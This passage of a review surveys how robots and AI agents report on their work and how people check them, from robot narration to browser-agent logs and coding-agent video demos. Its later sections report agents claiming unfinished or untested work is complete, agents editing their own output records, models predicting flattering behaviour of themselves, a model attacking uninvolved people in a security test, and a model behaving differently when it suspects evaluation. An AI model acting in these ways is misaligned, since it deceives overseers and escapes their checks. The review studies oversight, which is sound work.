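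- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. The robot can give map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; or landmarks such as corridors and room numbers.
- **Locality** sets which part of the route to cover: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.
- **Specificity** sets how much to tell: one overall statement, one statement per floor, or every stretch of the route.

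There are four levels of abstraction and three of each of the others, which makes 36 ways to describe a route. The program labels the route with the chosen vocabulary, cuts it down to the chosen area, divides it into segments and fills in a sentence template for each one. Here is one trip from the third floor to the seventh at two settings, with the long version paraphrased:

| | For a researcher | For someone walking with the robot |
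|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Landmarks | Distances and times |
| Locality | Whole route | Seventh floor |
| Specificity | Every stretch | One overall statement |
| Account | The robot left office 3201 and followed the 3200 corridor. It rode the elevator up to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge, went by the kitchen and along the 7400 corridor, and arrived at office 7416. | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." |

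The longer account contains more facts, but the short one can be better for revealing a delay. If someone had blocked the robot's way on the seventh floor for five minutes, the short account would give 375 seconds instead of 75, and a listener who knew the building would realise that something had held the robot up. The long account would not change. Veloso (2017) lists "Why are you late?" among the questions that people might ask such a robot, but neither account includes the reason for a delay.

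Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 accounts for 24 routes and counted the words. The most detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the overall statements between 10 and 18. This confirms that the settings change the text, but the researchers didn't test whether listeners understood the robot better or whether people know which setting they need.

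### Finding out why the cup isn't in the sink

Someone has to write a template for each kind of event, and a home robot can fail in ways that no template covers. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to narrate a real one-armed robot doing housework, including taking a dirty cup to the sink.

Their system, RONAR, first chooses key moments from the robot's data. It looks for large changes in the camera image, movements of the robot's joints and moves to a new step in the task. The language model turns each moment into summaries of the surroundings, the state of the robot's parts and the progress of its plan, and then writes a narration from these summaries and its own earlier narrations. The user can choose how much detail she gets. For a cup that is too far away, the three modes might produce something like this (the wording is invented):

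- **Alert:** "I can't reach the cup."
- **Info:** "I'm at the table and can see the cup, but it's too far away for me to pick up."
- **Debug:** "Step 3 of 6, pick up cup: failed. Arm at its limit of 0.52 m. Distance to cup: 0.71 m."

Choosing key moments loses information, as it does in HIGHLIGHTS. The recordings averaged 1,018 frames. With all three kinds of data, a selection of about 250 frames captured 74 percent of the failures, and a selection of 19 frames captured 62 percent.

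Wang and colleagues then asked 24 people to find and explain four failures in the cup task. People who used the narrations with key images were about as accurate as people who used plain video, but significantly faster. Adding the raw sensor data to the video did not make people more accurate. This fits the difference between Huber and colleagues' saliency maps and Pierson's charts, where low-level detail seemed to help only after someone had condensed it.

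The sensor data from inside the robot was still useful, but people needed it in words. When Wang and colleagues gave their system only the camera images, it was much worse at working out when and why the robot had failed.

This is a small study of one robot in one home. Finding a past failure is also easier than predicting the next one. The system was slow because it called the language model twice for each narration, and this delay is a problem for anyone who needs an alert before a failure happens.

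### When watching isn't enough to correct a robot

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares showing and telling more directly, using a real robot arm that people taught by demonstrating a task. Suppose someone shows the arm three times how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup within two degrees of upright each time, but passes a laptop at distances of 10, 40 and 25 centimetres. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy watching the cup to think about it.

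Merker and colleagues express this problem in a formula for the probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory *τ*:

*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σᵢ *β*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(*τ*))

Here *φ*ᵢ(*τ*) measures one feature of the trajectory (such as its distance from the laptop), *θ*ᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and *β*ᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If *β*ᵢ is zero, the term is zero whatever *θ*ᵢ is, so the demonstrations contain no information about whether she cares about that feature.

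The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. A spread of 30 centimetres can't be compared directly with a spread of two degrees, so the robot compares each feature's spread with the spread in simulated runs where that feature did or didn't matter. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

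People gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after only watching what the robot had learned to do or getting no guidance. A person watching the arm has the same problem the robot had in interpreting her demonstrations. If the arm passes close to the laptop, she can't tell whether the robot has learned that the laptop doesn't matter or has learned nothing about laptops. She may also be looking at the cup and not notice.

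So telling can work better than showing even when the agent has a body. But the sentence gave the result of a calculation that the arm's movement didn't reveal, so this was another comparison between forms with different content. And the study measured how well people taught the robot rather than how well they could predict its behaviour.

### Does it matter if the robot is in the room?

Much of this evidence comes from people who watched recordings. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) notes that video omits things that shape people's impression of a robot, such as motor noise, and that sounds and distractions in real places can make the robot's messages harder to follow. It also cites meta-analyses in which the differences between online and in-person results can be subtle and depend on the context.

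Direct comparisons suggest that measures of understanding carry over better than measures of feeling. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people followed spoken repair instructions that had already been tested online. The in-person version also required them to handle wires and check a lamp. These are the average ratings:

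| Rating | Online | In person | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.21 | 4.60 | No (p = 0.37) |
| Understanding | 4.21 | 4.25 | No (p = 0.89) |
| Trust and competence | 5.74 | 4.87 | Yes (p = 0.037) |

People trusted the robot less in person, contrary to the idea that physical presence builds trust. This study measured understanding only by what participants reported, but accuracy scores in the study by Wortham and colleagues were also similar for people in the room and people watching a video.

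Ngo and colleagues repeated part of an earlier online study in person, with 24 participants and a different robot. The robot failed to pick up a block, then explained itself by looking at the block, moving its arm, projecting an image or speaking. In the conditions that both studies included, people gave neutral ratings both times when asked how unexpected the robot's behaviour was. This is fairly weak confirmation, because each pairing of a failure with an explanation had only six participants. The in-person participants found speech the most humanlike explanation, and 79 percent wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened. The study recorded these preferences but did not test what people had learned.

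People in the room can also interfere with the robot. The online study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a stapler when it should fetch a water bottle. Someone watching a video may see the robot put the stapler down and get the bottle, but someone standing next to it may stop it as soon as it touches the stapler and never learn that it can correct itself. What an owner learns about her robot therefore depends partly on her patience, which a video study can't measure.

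### Failures that are too costly to stage

A buyer most needs to know how a robot behaves when something goes badly wrong, which is also the hardest thing to show on a real one. Wang and colleagues could cause failures by rearranging furniture because the worst likely result was a dropped cup, and a person could take over by remote control. Staging other failures, such as a burst tyre on a busy motorway, can be costly or dangerous, so simulation is the usual substitute.

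A simulated clip shows what the policy does in the simulator, where the cup may be less slippery than a real one and the camera image cleaner. Small differences like these can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Even the real robot in Han and colleagues' replay ended up a few centimetres off when it received the same commands twice, and a simulator can also misrepresent the robot, the objects or the room. The viewer usually can't see such errors, because a simulated grasp looks equally convincing whether the robot holds the cup or drops it.

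People may also react differently to a simulated robot. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people let a real robot come closer than one in virtual reality, completed more tasks with a real robot and felt more need to adapt to it. Another experiment found no significant difference in trust or engagement between virtual reality, a screen and the real world. The differences in how close people stood also shrank with time. Practice in a simulator may therefore prepare people reasonably well, if they get enough of it.

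*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes a study in which participants assembled objects with a robot in matched laboratory and simulated set-ups. To make the comparison fair, both set-ups used identical pictures of the task and a "traffic light" that regulated how fast participants worked. A manufacturer could similarly compare real and simulated runs of its robot on safe tasks before using simulated clips of dangerous ones. There would be little reason to trust a simulator with a full cup of coffee if it were wrong about an empty cup, though a simulator that passed this test might still be wrong about how coffee spills.

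## Software agents that report on their own work

A software agent built on a language model is easier to record than a robot because everything it does passes through a computer, so no camera is needed. A user gives the agent a task in ordinary words, and it may spend hours clicking links or running commands. The user usually does something else meanwhile and comes back to a finished result, so she has to find out afterwards what the agent did.

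### What there is to inspect

Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser, is typical in what it shows users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch the browser live, and afterwards review screenshots, a log of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a final answer. Many agents also have written instructions from their user or maker, such as "run the tests before you finish".

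| Material | What it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen recording or screenshots | Record of a run | Misses whatever happens off screen |
| Full log of steps | Record of a run, mixed with the agent's comments | Long, and the comments can be wrong |
| Summary by the agent or another model | Statement about a past run | The writer decides what to include, and can make mistakes |
| Plan | Statement of expected behaviour in one run | The agent may depart from it |
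| Instructions | Statement of how the agent should always behave | The agent may not follow them |

The comments in a log can mislead people who treat the whole log as a record of what happened. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

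Instructions resemble the rule summaries that Hayes and Shah's system generated from a robot's past behaviour, but they are written before the agent acts and state what somebody wants it to do. An instruction is a better guide to what the agent will do if other software enforces it. Magentic-UI, for example, is designed to hold back irreversible actions until the user approves them. This limit works even when the language model ignores its instructions, as long as the software recognises which actions are irreversible.

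### Checking a browser agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave Magentic-UI several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common mistake, which happened six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed this.

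Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. One was a flowchart of the main actions. Another was a short text with links from its claims to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. Participants in the second study used these to judge finished answers, and they could still open the full log:

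| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The three summaries came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it overlooked half the page.

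In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. The answers came from an agent running GPT-5, a leading model in 2025. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77 percent) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73 percent) with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

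People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But people who missed an error were also more confident with it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist may have contributed, because the researchers had filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had people check the evidence more directly. Their system, of the same name, picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens live copies with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. This leaves people much less to look through. In 96 recorded runs, the agent took about twelve steps on average, and the researchers judged that only three mattered for checking the answer.

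Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four others with an ordinary display that had source links. They had the log of the agent's steps in both cases. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the links, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. With the links, people often opened a browser and repeated the agent's searches themselves, which was slow but worked fairly well.

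HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages. In a separate evaluation, it missed about 14 percent of the pages the researchers considered necessary. Someone who checks only the chosen pages may not notice that one is missing.

*AgentGUI* (2026) describes a display for long runs that also saved time. In its study, eight people looked up facts about an agent's work. They were 59 seconds faster with the display than with an existing dashboard on questions about how the agent had spent its time, and 74 seconds faster on questions about what it had produced. These questions tested whether people could find information, which is easier than judging whether the work was good.

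### Defects that nobody looked for

Checking code is harder, because code can run without visible failure and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work that contained such silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They found many more defects in some tasks than in others, yet their confidence was about the same across tasks.

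One alternative is to involve people while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people used it and found errors that, according to the study, a later review would have missed. But having to stay involved removes much of the reason for using an agent. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running and do other things.

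None of these studies gave a recording, a log and a summary to separate groups, so they can't show which form works best by itself. Participants usually had several forms at once. The tasks were also short, and few participants were affected by the results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in their real work.

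### A video demonstration

Programmers have started asking agents for recordings. A coding agent usually checks its work with automated tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. But a test covers only what its author thought of. A test might pass because a function saves three rows of data, even though the button that should call it is missing from the page. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, Simon Willison (2026) writes that he never trusts a feature "until I've seen it running with my own eye".

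Willison later made a tool for recording videos of web applications. In *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026), he asked a coding agent running GPT-5.5 to demonstrate a new feature of Datasette, his software for exploring and publishing data. The agent wrote a storyboard, a text file that lists every click and pause, and created a database for the demonstration. The tool then followed the storyboard in a browser and recorded the session. In the video, three pasted rows are previewed and saved, and then a new table is created from other pasted data.

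An agent's video demo of its work shows things that tests often leave out, such as whether a user can find a button, what a preview looks like and whether the parts work together. But the demo is scripted and recorded after the work is done, so it doesn't show how the agent wrote the code, which attempts failed or how the software handles less tidy data.

The storyboard also replaces the browser's clipboard with a simple stand-in, so the video could show "Copied" even if copying failed in an ordinary browser. The substitution is probably innocent, since automated browsers often restrict clipboard access, but a viewer wouldn't know about it without reading the storyboard.

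Some defects also don't show on screen. The same newsletter describes a bug that the model Claude Fable found in another of Willison's projects, a library for working with databases. One way of deleting rows never saved the change permanently, and it stopped later changes from being saved too. Everything looked right until the program closed the database and reopened it, when the deleted row was back and the new data was gone. A test that reopened the database would have caught the bug, but in a video that ended before this point, the feature would have appeared to work.

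A recording's reliability also depends on how it is made, and the safest kind is one that the agent can't change. Showboat, Willison's earlier tool, runs commands for an agent and copies their output into a document for the user. Willison has seen agents edit that document directly, which could leave it with output that no command produced.

### What agents put in their reports

Most users probably start with the message an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents took about 61 actions per session, and their reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. These figures were no different in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent, so a report that leaves out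 many actions is not a sign that the agent's work needs correcting.

Zhang and colleagues found that only a quarter of a browser agent's steps matter for checking its answer, so a good summary should leave out most of the log. But it is hard to tell whether a summary left out the right things. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a practical test that compares the next instructions given on the basis of a report with those given after the missing facts are put back. If the instructions change, the report left out something important.

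Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports describe the original plan instead of what the agent did. In general the reports didn't, but they resembled the plan more as the agent departed further from it. This is unfortunate, because users most need an accurate report when the work didn't go as planned.

Outright errors in these reports tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a check of coding agents' final reports against the record of their work. In all nine reports that the record didn't support, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. In four of the nine unsupported reports, the agent stated or implied that code worked although it had never run the final version. One agent said that its web-research program was validated and that all its citations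 worked, one round after an evaluation had found no matching citations in either test case.

So an admission of failure seems much more reliable than a claim of success. A user could save time by accepting the admissions and checking only the claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research on developers' complaints, which recommended linking status reports to the commands the agent ran and the changes it made. The user could then check "all tests pass" against the test output.

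Another option is to have a second model read the log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether models can find important choices that an agent didn't mention to its user and point to the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete. A second model can make mistakes too, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it summarised game-playing agents, so readers need the evidence as well as the summary.

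### Asking an agent what it would do

A user could ask an agent how it would behave before delegating anything to it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how accurate such answers are. The study gave 12 language models and model settings nine sets of tests, on topics such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. One set measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Models do this more in some school and university subjects than in others, so the study asked each model to predict its own rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted zero for every subject.

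These are the average correlations between predictions and behaviour, where 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour and 0 means they were no help.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
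| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved in the tests | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general, which suggests that they lacked useful knowledge of their own habits. The newest models in the study did no better at this than the smaller ones. The answers about themselves were also flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for an AI agent in general.

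Records of past behaviour helped somewhat. The correlation was 0.19 when a model was given its own results from other parts of a test, and 0.28 when a different model was given the same results. A user who has an agent's log therefore has no obvious reason to prefer the agent's own interpretation of it.

Watching an agent does not always work better than asking it. Blandfort and Pawar also ran the models on newly written scenarios similar to the tests, and the models' behaviour in these had an average correlation of 0.14 with their behaviour in the real tests. The exception was a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, where the correlation was 0.56. So a run can be a poor guide even to situations that look similar. For the tests that involved long tasks, the models also had to predict their behaviour from the opening situation alone, which would be difficult even with good self-knowledge.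 Other studies have found that models' stated values predict their behaviour in some settings.

A model can also judge an action correctly and take it anyway. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a security test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, but caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models they compared showed this gap between judgement and action, though it was clear in only three when the models were asked just whether the person was real.

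The researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm, not whether the model would carry one out, so the answer wasn't quite a failed prediction. But a supervisor who heard it would reasonably have expected the model not to attack.

### Who chooses the run

An agent that demonstrates its own work decides what the reviewer sees. Suppose one program works on 95 percent of inputs and another on only 60 percent. If an agent can try up to five inputs and film one that works, it will get a good video 99 percent of the time even with the worse program, so the video gives the reviewer almost no evidence about which program she has.

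If she picks five inputs at random, all five will work 77 percent of the time with the better program (0.95⁵) and 8 percent of the time with the worse one (0.6⁵). Five successes are therefore about ten times as likely with the better program.

An agent's demonstration can be weak evidence even when the agent isn't hiding anything. If it has misunderstood the task, the misunderstanding will probably shape both the work and the demonstration. For example, the agent in the aquarium task assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. A video of it looking up the prices for non-residents would have looked competent.

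Choosing her own runs won't help the reviewer much if she doesn't know where to look. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* chose their own checks and still missed defects, and five random inputs will almost never reveal a fault that affects one input in a thousand. An agent's demonstration can at least show her a feature she wouldn't have known to try, and she can then change the demonstration. Willison's storyboard is an ordinary text file, so a reviewer could replace one of the three tidy rows with an incomplete one and film the result.

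When a reviewer tests the agent itself, rather than a program it wrote, the agent may recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think that one newer model may have attacked less, in part because it suspected it was being evaluated. A reviewer can reduce this problem by picking runs at random from the logs of the agent's ordinary work, which it had less reason to treat as a test.
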